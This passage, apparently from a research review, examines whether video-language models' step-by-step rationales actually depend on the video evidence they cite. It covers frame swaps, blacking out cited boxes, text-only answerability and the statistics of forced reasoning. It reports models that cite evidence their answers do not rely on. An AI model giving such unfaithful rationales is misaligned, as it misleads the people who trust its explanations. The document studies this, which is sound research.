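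Rejecting the boilerplate hypothesis doesn't establish that the rationales are true, and vocabulary overlap is of little help in determining whether they are. Rationales written from one real frame shared barely more vocabulary with the originals than rationales written from black frames did. In the 32B model, the overlap was 0.236 for one real frame and 0.235 for black frames. In the 7B model, the values were 0.162 and 0.148.

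When the frames were black, the model must have invented any object or action in its rationale. Counting these would measure how readily the models describe things they haven't seen, but Fan and colleagues report only accuracy, overlap and flips for this condition.

### Why a wrong video scores below no video

On the questions in the degradation test, the 32B model scored 38.5% with no frames and the 7B model scored 40.3%. With wrong videos, the 32B model gave the originally correct letter on only 21% to 24% of questions, and the 7B model did so on 29%. The models therefore did 11 to 18 points worse with the wrong video than with none.

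Refusals, which count as errors here, account for part of this gap, but they can't explain most of it for the 7B model. In the main swap test, that model gave a strictly readable letter for 162 wrong videos, and only 46 of those letters (28%) were the originally correct ones. The wrong videos seem to have drawn it away from the options that the text alone would favour. For example, if a question asks what a cook adds after the onions and the replacement video shows another cook adding tomatoes, then tomatoes is the right answer for that video, even though the answer key still lists garlic.

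The prompt explains little of the difference. Fan and colleagues used the direct prompt when they removed the video and the forced prompt for the wrong videos, but they also used the forced prompt for black frames, where the models scored 40.6% and 36.8%. These scores are close to the no-video scores, as expected if the models answer from the text when they can see nothing. Sethuraman and colleagues observed the same behavior directly. When a cooking video was blacked out, the 32B and 7B models chose "Cannot determine" only 14.2% and 15.6% of the time. In more than 70% of their errors, they chose the answer suggested by the usual order of a recipe.

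A model that ignored its input would have scored about 40% with any video. Scores well below that are further evidence that the videos influenced the answers.

Models sometimes score about as well with the wrong video as with no video. *CineMME* (2026), a benchmark of short narrative clips with six answer options, tested three newer models with clips from unrelated stories. The models scored 22.5%, 29.4% and 30.4%, slightly above their text-only scores of 22.2%, 26.9% and 28.0%. The comparison is rough because the wrong-clip scores cover 922 questions, while the text-only scores cover all 1,600.

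The difference from Video-MME may be due to how much the text reveals about the answers. *CineMME* rewrote its incorrect options over two rounds to make them harder to dismiss, which cut Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy with the video from 68.2% to 20.2%. If a model can answer few questions correctly from the text alone, a misleading video can turn few correct answers into wrong ones.

### How much can be answered without watching?

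On Fan and colleagues' larger samples, the 32B model scored about 42% without video and the 7B model scored about 37%. *Watch Before You Answer* reports similar no-video scores for the same models, 41.3% for the 32B and 39.2% for the 7B.

A score of 42% doesn't mean that the text settles 42% of the questions, because guessing contributes too. Suppose the model knows the answer from the text for a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options for the rest. Its accuracy is then

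k + (1 − k)/4.

Setting this equal to 0.42 gives k = 0.23 for the 32B model, and setting it equal to 0.37 gives k = 0.16 for the 7B model. Under this simplified account, the 32B model can answer about a quarter of the questions from the text, and the 7B model about a sixth. In practice the division isn't sharp, because a model can often rule out one or two options and guess among the rest.

Stronger models score much higher without the video. In *Watch Before You Answer*, GPT-5 scored 48.2% on Video-MME without it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored with 16 frames of the video. Some of these gains may come from benchmark questions that leaked into the models' training data.

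The same work casts doubt on the score below 15% that Video-MME's creators reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro without video. The model scored 41.4% when the researchers tested it themselves. They think the difference probably comes from the prompt, because a slight rewording can make the model guess instead of refusing to answer without a video. The original score may therefore have reflected the model's willingness to answer more than the difficulty of the questions.

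The text of a question can reveal its answer in several ways. One Video-MME question about Spider-Man offers vague locations such as "in a factory" alongside one specific option, the back of a Spider-Man with four robotic arms. The detail suggests that somebody wrote this option after watching the video. Another question asks why someone hit a car with a hammer, and the only option that makes much sense is to show how solid the car is. A model can answer other questions from general knowledge, and sometimes it guesses a likely scene that happens to match the real one.

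Giving a model a single frame often improves its accuracy little over no video. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on Video-MME, it scored 40% without video, 42% with one frame, 66% with 32 frames and 64% with those 32 frames shuffled. Fan and colleagues' degradation test showed a very similar pattern in an older model with half as many frames. On the MMWorld benchmark, however, one frame was enough for Qwen3-VL-8B to score 67%, compared with 68% for 32 frames.

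The problem is more common in newer benchmarks. In the audit by Song and colleagues, models could come within five points of full-video accuracy on 35 of the 115 benchmarks without any visual input, by using the answer options, the questions or other items from the same benchmark. This was true of 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that language models, which now help write many of the questions, leave patterns that other models can exploit.

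Frame order also matters little on many benchmarks. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues completed the relevant tests, accuracy with shuffled frames was a median of 96% of full-video accuracy. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two sizes of another model, LLaVA-OneVision, kept more than 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of the true order included zero.

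These results partly reflect the questions, since models lose much more when a question depends on timing. On *Moment-Video*, shuffling the frames lowered three models' scores by 2.4 to 7.9 points, with the largest drop from 27.3% to 19.4%. Removing the frames that showed the decisive event lowered scores more, by 7.7 to 15 points. On TimeBlind's paired videos, Li and colleagues found that the share of cases GPT-5 solved fell from 46.3% to 3.0% with shuffled frames, 4.5% with one frame and 1.5% with the text alone.

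Researchers can also remove questions that models can answer from the text alone. *Kairos* (2026) gave its draft questions to five models without the videos and discarded any question that at least three answered correctly. This removed 19,430 of the 25,707 questions. On 1,017 questions from *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about remembering everyday events from first-person video, a text-only model scored 23.8%, just under the 25% expected from guessing.

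Video-MME had no such protection against today's models, so the model may have chosen some of the correct letters in the swap experiment without using the descriptions that precede them. Replacing the whole video changes everything in it that could influence the answer, so the swap cannot show whether the model used the specific evidence its rationale cites.

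## Does the answer depend on the evidence that the rationale cites?

A whole-video swap can't show whether the answer depends on the evidence the rationale cites, because it removes the rest of the video too. Suppose a rationale cites garlic in the third sampled frame, but the garlic is also visible in the tenth. The model may have taken its answer from either frame, and the swap removes both. To test the citation, an experimenter has to remove only the cited evidence.

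### Blacking out the cited boxes

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) ran such a test in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* They trained small models to write rationales in a fixed format. Each step contains a sub-question, an intermediate answer, a time span and the coordinates of a box, so a program can extract the time and location of the evidence that the model cites.

The model answers each question three times. It sees the unaltered video, then the video with its cited boxes blacked out, and then the video with boxes of the same sizes blacked out at random positions on the same frames. It writes a new rationale each time, but only the answer counts. The random boxes serve as a control, because any black box can disturb an answer. The cite gap is

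cite gap = f(cited) − f(random),

where f is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong under that mask.

In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions correctly. Blacking out the cited boxes makes 24 of those answers wrong (12%), and blacking out the random boxes makes 10 wrong (5%), so the cite gap is 7 percentage points. If eight questions fail under both masks, they cancel out, leaving 16 that fail only under the cited mask and two that fail only under the random one, which gives the same gap of (16 − 2)/200 = 7%. Whatever control is used, at most 12% of the correct answers can be attributed to the cited boxes.

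Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy had the models judge each option separately with a yes or no. A five-option question therefore counts as five answers, four of which should be "no".

### Exact and machine-labelled rationales

The models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, learned to cite evidence by training on two very different sets of rationales.

CLEVRER is a set of computer-generated videos of simple objects, such as a red cube and a rubber sphere, moving and colliding. Each question comes with a small program that computes the answer from a record of the scene. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran these programs and turned each program step that picks out an object or event into a step of the rationale, with its true time span and a box around the object. As a check, the programs reproduced the official answers to all 256,449 descriptive questions and explanatory options.

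NExT-QA consists of real videos with questions about what people and animals do and why. Nobody has marked where the evidence is in these videos, so a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote the training rationales after seeing the question and the correct option. It named two to four visible entities and a frame for each, and an object detector drew the boxes. The time span around each chosen frame covered two of the 16 frames the model would see.

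The NExT-QA rationales were much poorer. One of the researchers inspected 100 of them and found that the box was on the named entity in 70% of the steps. In 92 of the 100 rationales, every step only located and described something, such as a white dog. Training also paired the same steps with both a correct option, where the target answer was "yes", and a wrong option, where it was "no". A model could learn to write these steps without learning to base its answer on them.

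### Accurate boxes that hardly matter

The table gives the pooled results, including three further tests that remove different regions. The gaps, in percentage points, come from unrounded rates.

| What the mask removes | Correct answers tested | Flips under the mask | Flips under the control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER: cited boxes | 9,403 | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 |
| CLEVRER: annotated evidence boxes | 9,433 | 14.4% | 6.8% | 7.6 |
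| CLEVRER: decisive objects, in the whole video | 8,922 | 56.3% | 6.7% | 49.5 |
| NExT-QA: cited boxes | 20,666 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| NExT-QA: named entities, on every frame | 8,227 | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 |

On CLEVRER, blacking out the cited boxes flips about twice as many correct answers as the control does, but on NExT-QA it makes almost no difference. In one NExT-QA example, the question is what a baby does as a dog walks away, and the correct option is that it crawls to the dog. The model's rationale correctly cites the baby in three frames, but blacking out all three boxes doesn't change the model's answer.

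The two results for cited boxes each pool five models, and only three models are in both pools. But the contrast also appears within single models. One model trained on both sets of rationales has a cite gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 points on NExT-QA.

Checking the boxes' locations would not have revealed this difference. Such checks usually count a box as correct if its overlap with a reference box is at least half of the total area the two cover. On CLEVRER, the four models trained on its rationales met this standard for 76% to 78% of their boxes. On NExT-QA, where the reference was a new detection of the named entity, 60% to 62% of the boxes met the standard, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes of the same size. Benchmarks that score agreement with annotated evidence, such as *EG-VQA* (2026), measure the same kind of accuracy, so they cannot show whether the answer depends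 on that evidence.

Agreement with the detector overstates how accurate the NExT-QA boxes are, because the detector belongs to the same family as the one that drew the training boxes. When one of the researchers inspected 301 steps by eye, the box was clearly on the named entity in only 52% of them. Misplaced boxes don't explain the tiny cite gap, though, because the gap was still between −0.1 and 1.1 points among items where every box matched a detection.

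Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also ruled out several other explanations for the small gap on NExT-QA. The masks were larger there than on CLEVRER, covering about 4% of the pixels in the 16 frames against at most 2.4%. Among answers that became wrong when every frame was black, masking the cited boxes flipped 4.5% and masking random boxes flipped 3.9%, so the gap was not small simply because the models ignored the video. The random boxes overlapped the cited ones substantially, which could have hidden a difference, but the gap was still at most 0.6 points where they did not overlap. It was 0.7 points among the correct options, where a model's answer is easier to overturn than a rejection.

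### Unused evidence or redundant evidence?

A model may have a small cite gap because it never used the cited evidence, or because it used that evidence but found the same content elsewhere once the box turned black. In the baby example, the remaining frames still show the baby, so the model can get the same information from them.

To test for redundancy, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran the detector on all 16 frames for every entity that a rationale named, then blacked out every detection along with the original boxes. The control blacked out equal boxes elsewhere on the same frames. On average, the detector found a named entity on 14 of the 16 frames, while a citation covers only two. Removing the entities throughout flipped 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control. Among correct options, the figures were 18.0% and 7.6%.

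The cited boxes could not have produced all of this 4.7-point gap, since blacking them out flipped only 2.3% of answers in total. The gap also remained when the control boxes mostly landed on other people or objects, at 3.7 and 4.4 points in the two models tested. The answers therefore depend more on the entities the rationale names than on other things in the scene.

The evidence in CLEVRER videos is also redundant. Blacking out the annotated evidence at the relevant moments produced a gap of 7.6 points, but removing the decisive objects from the entire video produced a gap of 49.5 points. A test that blacks out a box on one or two frames can therefore greatly understate how much an answer depends on an object.

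The rationales written under the masks are harder to interpret. When the cited boxes were blacked out, the NExT-QA models cited the same box again in only 14% to 17% of steps, compared with 52% to 55% when random boxes were blacked out. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy think this fits redundancy. However, most of the new boxes were elsewhere on the same masked frames, and only 11% to 18% were on frames that hadn't been cited before. A model could find the cited object elsewhere on the same frame only if the original box had missed it, as many boxes had.

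Other results suggest that the models did not use the boxes. If redundancy were the whole explanation, the cite gap should grow when the citations cover more of the frames that show the entity. It did so in only one of five models, rising to 2.3 points where the citations covered at least 30% of those frames. Even where blacking out random boxes left the answer unchanged, the models repeated their original box in only about half of the steps, which suggests that the answer did not depend on that particular box.

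Redundancy and disuse probably both contribute. CLEVRER and NExT-QA differ in how long the evidence stays visible, how many frames a citation covers, and what the training rationales contain. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy suggest separating these factors by training on machine-labelled rationales for CLEVRER and on NExT-QA citations that follow an entity through the whole video.

### Confining the evidence to one place

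Another approach is to build videos in which the evidence appears only once. Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, first measured how redundant the evidence in existing videos is. They took 573 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly from NExT-GQA, a version of NExT-QA with marked time spans. After they deleted the marked evidence, the model answered 90.8% correctly, compared with 97.3% after they deleted a random stretch of the same length. Even removing whole frames, rather than boxes within them, left most answers correct.

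They then inserted a short clip of an everyday action into an unrelated video and wrote a question that only the clip could answer. Two people checked every question, and 725 remained. After the clip was deleted, fewer than 30% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers stayed correct, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's answer clearly depends on the evidence when nothing else in the video duplicates it.

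Shu and colleagues used these videos to test ten released models that cite a time span as their evidence. They deleted either the cited span or random spans of equal length, then compared the model's confidence in its original answer after each deletion. Their score is 0 when deleting the cited span affects confidence no more than deleting other footage, and 1 when deleting it typically reduces the model's probability for its original answer to about 50%.

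Nine of the ten models scored lower than their general-purpose base models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.60, while two models built on it, Video-Thinker and VideoChat-R1.5, scored −0.01 and 0.44. Even where the named span overlapped the inserted clip reasonably well, all ten scored below their base models. Redundancy can't explain this, because only the inserted clip shows the answer. Some of the difference may come from how the models choose their spans, since a span that covers only part of the clip leaves the rest visible.

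### Why a positive gap doesn't vindicate the rationale

On CLEVRER the answers depend on the cited boxes, but this does not show that the models computed the answers through their rationales, because models that write no rationale depend on the same evidence. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy blacked out the annotated regions, the gap was 6.3 points for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 6.7 and 7.1 points for two models trained to give only answers, and 9.7 and 11.9 points for two trained by reinforcement learning without written rationales. The gaps for the five models that wrote rationales were no larger overall, at 6.2 to 9.4 points.

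A positive cite gap shows that the rationale cites pixels that affect the answer, but not that writing the rationale influenced the answer. If the answer depends on a collision, blacking out the collision can change the answer even when the model chose its answer first and cited the collision afterwards.

Most of a CLEVRER scene is empty floor, so a random box often hides nothing of interest, and a cite gap may mean only that the cited box covered an object. The model trained only on NExT-QA rationales had a CLEVRER cite gap of 3.0 points, although just 15% of its boxes met the location standard. When the random box covered another object, its gap fell to 0.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. The other four models kept gaps of 3.4 to 8.3 points in this stricter comparison.

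An experimenter can test the written route more directly by changing the citation and leaving the video alone. Shu and colleagues took 128 questions on which the models had named the wrong time span, replaced it with the correct one in the reasoning text, and let the models continue. Video-Thinker's accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, about the same as when they inserted a random span. The same correction raised accuracy by 22.6 points in a model they had trained to rely on its spans, so the text of the citation did influence that model's answers. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did not edit their models' rationales in this way.

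### Black boxes are unnatural

Real videos rarely contain black rectangles, so a model may react to the rectangle as well as to the loss of what it hides. In the whole-entity test, the control boxes alone flipped 5.5% of the correct answers. Subtracting this control rate removes the general effect of blacking out that much of the picture. It may not remove the rectangle's entire effect, because a rectangle over the person the question is about could itself influence the model more than one over a wall.

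*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) reports that a reasoning model refused to answer 89.2% of questions about a blank video, but only 26.5% when a natural video showed the scene without the answer. Detecting that an input is damaged seems to be much easier than detecting that it lacks the necessary evidence. When a mask flips a model's answer, the flip may therefore be partly a response to the damage rather than to the missing evidence.

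Researchers have tried less conspicuous ways to remove evidence. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, studied a system that searches a long video for relevant frames and describes them in text before answering. They scrambled the retrieved frames so that objects became unrecognisable but some overall image statistics stayed the same. This changed 63.9% of the answers, but replaying the intact frames also changed 34.6%, because the system generated new descriptions each time. Without the second figure, more than half of the apparent effect would have been wrongly attributed to the scrambling.

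Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested models that zoom in on parts of a still image while reasoning. They replaced each requested close-up with one from a random part of the same image, so the models received a natural but irrelevant picture. On V*, a test of small details in large images, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6% for Mini-o3 but barely changed for DeepEyes (83.3% to 83.8%). DeepEyes's answers apparently did not depend on what the close-ups showed.

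Mini-o3's collapse in accuracy is less clear evidence of dependence than it looks, because the model often detected that the close-up was wrong and requested another. In 84.8% of cases it reached its request limit. Wang and colleagues found that forcing it to answer at that limit recovered some of the lost accuracy, but far from all. Even natural-looking replacements can therefore trigger behaviour that has little to do with the missing evidence.

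A flip also doesn't show whether the evidence had made the model more likely to give the answer that the evidence supports. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) tests this on still images by varying whether the evidence is relevant to the question. In one image, a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A close-up of the red umbrella should raise the probability of "red" when the question is about the woman, but not when it is about the boy. Masking tests on video could likewise record which answer each cited region makes more likely.

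### Needed evidence and sufficient evidence

The cite gap measures whether an answer needs the cited region, but not whether that region is enough to support the answer. Testing this would require keeping the cited boxes and removing everything else, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did not do. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) defines an equivalent test for whole frames, in which a set of frames is sufficient if the model's confidence in its original decision stays above a threshold when it is given only those frames.

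If ten frames all show the baby crawling, each may be sufficient for the answer without being necessary. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, found something similar in models that report when a described event happens. Training made the models better at using the event to place their answers, but did not detectably make them need it more. Three public models were 12 to 20 points more accurate than the model they were trained from. When the researchers moved the event to another part of the video, these models' answers followed it 15 to 21 points more often. But blacking out the event, compared with blacking out as many other frames, reduced the likelihood of the correct answer by no more than it had before training, within the precision of the test.

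On NExT-QA, a sufficiency test would help to distinguish redundant evidence from useless evidence. If a model could answer from its cited boxes alone, but not from boxes of equal size elsewhere, the cited boxes would contain usable evidence that the rest of the video duplicates. If it could not answer from the cited boxes, they would never have supported the answer. But these boxes cover only about 4% of the pixels, so the input video would be almost entirely black.

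*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty with still images by giving a separate model, GPT-4o, only the close-ups that the original model had requested. On V*, the close-ups were enough for GPT-4o to answer 59.4% of the questions for DeepEyes and 41.0% of those for Pixel-Reasoner, another zooming model. Replacing the close-ups with wrong ones lowered the two models' own accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.6 points, while inserting mistakes into their written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2. DeepEyes' close-ups therefore often contained enough to answer the question, but its answers depended far more on its written reasoning.

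## Did forced reasoning improve accuracy in the same experiment?

A rationale can depend on the video, and even cite evidence the answer needs, without making the answer more likely to be right. To test whether forced reasoning improved accuracy, Fan and colleagues gave each model the same Video-MME questions under the direct prompt and the forced prompt, both times with the right video. The 32B model answered 300 questions, 25 from each of the benchmark's 12 task types, and the 7B model answered 396, 33 from each type.

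Forced reasoning lowered the score of both models under both scorers, although not every drop is statistically significant:

| Model and scorer | Correct, direct | Correct, forced | Difference (points) | 90% interval | p | p after Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, permissive | 185 of 300 | 178 of 300 | −2.33 | −6.33 to +1.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 32B, strict | 185 of 300 | 169 of 300 | −5.33 | −9.33 to −1.33 | 0.048 | 0.125 |
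| 7B, permissive | 234 of 396 | 211 of 396 | −5.81 | −9.60 to −2.02 | 0.019 | 0.077 |
| 7B, strict | 234 of 396 | 205 of 396 | −7.32 | −11.11 to −3.28 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

A response with no readable letter counts as wrong here. Every direct response contained a readable letter, so the choice of scorer affects only the forced responses. To compute the intervals, Fan and colleagues resampled the questions 50,000 times, keeping each question's two answers together, and took the middle 90% of the resulting differences.

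### How McNemar's test compares paired answers

Questions that a model gets right under both prompts, or wrong under both, give no reason to prefer either prompt. McNemar's test therefore uses only the others. Let b be the number of questions the model gets right only under the direct prompt, and c the number it gets right only under the forced prompt. If the prompts were equally good, each of these b + c questions would be as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, set out alongside several alternatives, doubles the probability of a split at least this uneven in the observed direction:

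p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, x) / 2^(b + c), summed over x from 0 to the smaller of b and c.

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. In one example, 16 of 161 cancer patients had a complete response only after a further course of treatment, and 6 had one only before it. The exact test gives p = 0.053. The calculation excludes the 139 patients whose status stayed the same.

Fan and colleagues don't report b and c, but their other figures nearly determine them. For the 32B model under strict scoring, b − c must be 185 − 169 = 16, and only b = 37 and c = 21 also give p = 0.048. For the 7B model, the difference is 29, and b = 60 and c = 31 fit both the p-value and its corrected value. Forced reasoning therefore gained about 21 correct answers for the 32B model and about 31 for the 7B model, but lost nearly twice as many in each case.

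### Why 0.048 becomes 0.125

The more tests a study runs, the more likely it is that at least one looks significant by luck. Fan and colleagues declared four primary tests: the comparison of prompts for each model, and the test for each model of whether accuracy falls steadily as the video degrades. Under strict scoring, Holm's correction of the four p-values works out as follows:

| Test | p | Multiplier | Product | Corrected p |
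|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, forced against direct | 0.003 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 32B, degradation order | 1/24 = 0.042 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 7B, degradation order | 1/24 = 0.042 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 32B, forced against direct | 0.048 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.125 |

The last two rows follow from a further rule, which *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* writes as a running maximum. Each corrected value is the largest product up to that point in the list. Without this rule, the 32B comparison would pass at 0.048 even though two tests with stronger evidence had failed.

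The 32B result is therefore not significant because of the tests ranked above it. The degradation tests could not reach significance in second place, because their lowest possible p-value is 1/24. If Fan and colleagues had declared only the two prompt comparisons, the corrected p-values would have been 0.006 and 0.048, and both drops would have been significant.

The choice of scorer matters just as much. Fan and colleagues made the strict scorer primary after seeing the data, and the 7B result survives their correction only under that scorer. Under permissive scoring, the corrected p-value is 0.077 (0.019 × 4, calculated from unrounded values). They disclose this, and they had a good reason to distrust the permissive scorer, which converts refusals into answer letters. But they did not preregister the study, so neither the scorer nor the list of four tests comes from a plan made before the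 results.

A less cautious test would not have changed these conclusions. Fagerland and colleagues found that, at a 5% significance level, the exact test gave false positives barely 3% of the time even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Using the counts above, this lowers the 32B model's p-value under strict scoring from 0.048 to 0.036, or 0.109 after correction. The same calculation for the 7B model under permissive scoring gives 0.015, or 0.059 after correction.

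The direction of the 7B result is more certain than its significance. Forced reasoning lowered accuracy under both scorers and in every subset of readable responses that Fan and colleagues tried, and the 90% interval for the change was below zero each time. They treat those further analyses as exploratory.

### Thirty-eight unreadable responses

The direction of the 32B result depends on whether the 38 forced responses in which the strict scorer found no letter are included. The scorer found a letter in the other 262 forced responses (87.3%) and in all of the direct ones. On those 262 questions, the forced prompt produced 169 correct answers and the direct prompt 161, which puts forced reasoning 3.05 points ahead (90% interval −0.76 to +6.87, p = 0.23).

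On the remaining 38 questions, direct answering got 24 right, while the forced responses, which were unreadable, score zero by definition. Combined with forced reasoning's net gain of 8 on the other questions, this leaves it with 16 fewer correct answers overall. Of the 37 questions that only direct answering got right, 24 had unreadable forced responses and 13 had a readable wrong letter.

Leaving out the 38 questions makes forced reasoning look better than it was, because those are the questions on which it failed to produce an answer. They weren't unusually hard, since direct answering got 63% of them right, about the same as its overall 62%. Fan and colleagues therefore attribute the change of sign to selection and don't present it as an improvement.

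Counting all 38 as wrong could also be unfair if the model had stated its answer in an unusual form. The permissive scorer found a letter in 37 of them, but only nine of those letters (24%) were correct, although Fan and colleagues describe them as "mostly correct". Guessing would give about the same rate, and roughly 60% should have been right if the model had been stating real answers. Most of the letters probably came from refusals or passing mentions of an option.

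Some responses may also have been cut off before reaching the answer. Fan and colleagues don't report the maximum length they allowed. The longest forced responses from the two models were similar, at 413 and 438 words, even though the 32B model's responses were more than twice as long on average. A shared length limit would explain this similarity, but the similarity doesn't prove there was one.

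A limit on response length can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, 1,319 school maths problems. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of its responses were cut off and it scored 51.6%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% were cut off and it scored 93.2%. Verma also scored one set of this model's outputs with three different answer-extraction rules and got accuracies of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The lowest came from a rule that sometimes took a number from the middle of the working as the final answer.

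Reading the 38 responses would settle the 32B question. If they are refusals, forced reasoning did make the model lose answers. If they are unfinished, the loss reflects a setting of the experiment. In that case, if the finished responses had matched direct answering's 24 correct answers, forced reasoning would have led by eight answers, or 2.7 points over the full 300 questions.

Unreadable responses matter much less for the 7B model. The strict scorer could read 96.0% of its forced responses. On the 343 questions where the scorer could read the model's responses to every prompt Fan and colleagues tried, forced reasoning was still 5.54 points behind (p = 0.034, uncorrected).

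### No gain detected, or no difference?

Under permissive scoring, the 32B model's p-value of 0.43 gives no good evidence of a difference between the prompts, but it doesn't show that they are equally good. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain how to test for equivalence in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. Researchers first set bounds on how large a difference can be without mattering. They can then call two conditions equivalent if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside those bounds.

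Fan and colleagues used equivalence bounds of ±5 points. The permissive interval for the 32B model runs from −6.33 to +1.67, crossing the lower bound. The strict interval reaches −9.33, and the interval for readable responses alone reaches +6.87. None of the three establishes equivalence, and Fan and colleagues don't claim it. They chose the bounds after the fact, so even an interval inside them would have been weaker evidence than Tomek and colleagues ask for.

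The sample was too small to settle the matter. Shortly before the video study, the same three researchers published a formula for the smallest difference that a paired comparison can reliably detect. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), Zhuang, Li and Fan applied it to compressed text models. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the formula is

smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(ρ / m),

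where m is the number of questions and ρ is the share on which exactly one of the two conditions is correct. For the 32B model under strict scoring, ρ is about 58/300 = 0.19, which gives 7.1 points. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a real gain or loss of 3 or 4 points. With all 2,700 Video-MME questions and the same ρ, the figure would fall to about 2.4 points. Zhuang and colleagues also advise researchers to report b and c, which would have made this calculation possible without working backwards from p-values.

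The results don't establish that forced reasoning harms the smaller model more than the larger one, either. The two drops differ by only 2.0 points under strict scoring and 3.5 under permissive scoring, and the standard error of each difference is about 3.5 points, treating the two samples as independent. Although only one drop is statistically significant, the true drops could easily be the same size. The models diverge clearly only when the analysis excludes unreadable responses, which is also when the selection problem is worst.

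### Answering first

Compared with the direct prompt, the forced prompt has a longer instruction, requires a numbered format and puts a long text before the answer. Any of these could lower accuracy. Fan and colleagues therefore added an answer-first prompt, which tells the model to write "Answer: X" on its own line and then justify it in at least five numbered steps, each citing a frame. Because the model writes the letter before the steps, the instruction to write the steps can influence the letter but the steps themselves can't.

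The 32B model scored about 2 points higher with the answer-first prompt than with direct answering. The 7B model scored 0.76 points lower under permissive scoring and 3.79 points lower under strict scoring. Only the 3.79-point drop has a 90% interval that excludes zero, and that drop seems to come from formatting. The strict scorer could parse only 90.7% of the 7B model's answer-first responses. On questions where it could parse the responses to every prompt, the model scored 1.16 points higher with the answer-first prompt than with direct answering.

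Requiring numbered steps therefore reduced accuracy little when the model gave its answer before them. Under permissive scoring, the 7B model got 231 questions right when it answered first and 211 when it answered last. Answering first thus recovered 20 of the 23 correct answers lost under the forced prompt. Fan and colleagues don't test this difference.

Fan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, at least under permissive scoring, the control rules out a pure effect of the answer's position. Direct and answer-first responses both start with the letter, and only the forced prompt puts it at the end. The loss could therefore still come from the answer's position, mistakes in the reasoning steps, or the amount of text between the question and the letter. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't account for output length, the complexity of the instructions or the burden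 of complying with them. They propose a further prompt that asks for a text of the same length without any reasoning. One way to do this would be to have the model copy out the question several times before it answers.

### Questions the model missed without the video

Forced reasoning might help on questions that need the video but hurt on those that don't. To check this, Fan and colleagues picked out the questions that each model had answered wrongly when it received no frames. On the 32B model's 174 such questions, forced reasoning got one more right than direct answering did (0.57 percentage points). On the 7B model's 250, it got six fewer right (2.40 points).

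Subtraction gives the results for the other questions, which the models had answered correctly without the video. Fan and colleagues don't state which scorer they used for this analysis, so the table covers both. It shows the net change in correct answers when the model switches from direct to forced reasoning.

| Model and scorer | All questions | Missed without the video | Answered without the video |
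|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, if permissive | −7 of 300 | +1 of 174 | −8 of 126 |
| 32B, if strict | −16 of 300 | +1 of 174 | −17 of 126 |
| 7B, if permissive | −23 of 396 | −6 of 250 | −17 of 146 |
| 7B, if strict | −29 of 396 | −6 of 250 | −23 of 146 |

Questions that the 7B model could answer without the video account for 74% to 79% of its net loss in accuracy. Its accuracy on these questions dropped by 12 to 16 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that forced reasoning caused errors on some easier questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

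The split itself could produce much of this pattern, because the run without video used the direct prompt. Suppose the video doesn't help on 40 questions, so the model guesses among the four options under both prompts. Suppose also that it repeats its no-video guess when answering directly with the video, but makes a new, independent guess when forced to reason. Without the video, the model gets ten questions right by luck. On those ten, direct answering with the video is always right, and forced reasoning is right on two or three. On the other 30, direct answering is always wrong, and forced reasoning is right on seven or eight. Both prompts average ten correct answers overall, but forced reasoning appears to greatly reduce accuracy on the first group and considerably improve it on the second.

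The split therefore favours direct answering on the questions the model got right without the video, and forced reasoning on those it missed. The answer-first results suggest the same bias. On the 174 questions the 32B model missed without the video, answering first gained seven correct answers over direct answering, even though the reasoning came too late to affect the chosen letter. The gain across all 300 questions was only about six, so there was none on the rest. It would be fairer to use a separate model to decide which questions can be answered without the video, or to repeat the no-video run with the forced-reasoning prompt and report results under both splits.

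Even with a bias in its favour, forced reasoning gave the 32B model one more correct answer on the questions it had missed and the 7B model six fewer. Neither result suggests that the overall average hides a large benefit on questions that need the video.

### How far the result extends

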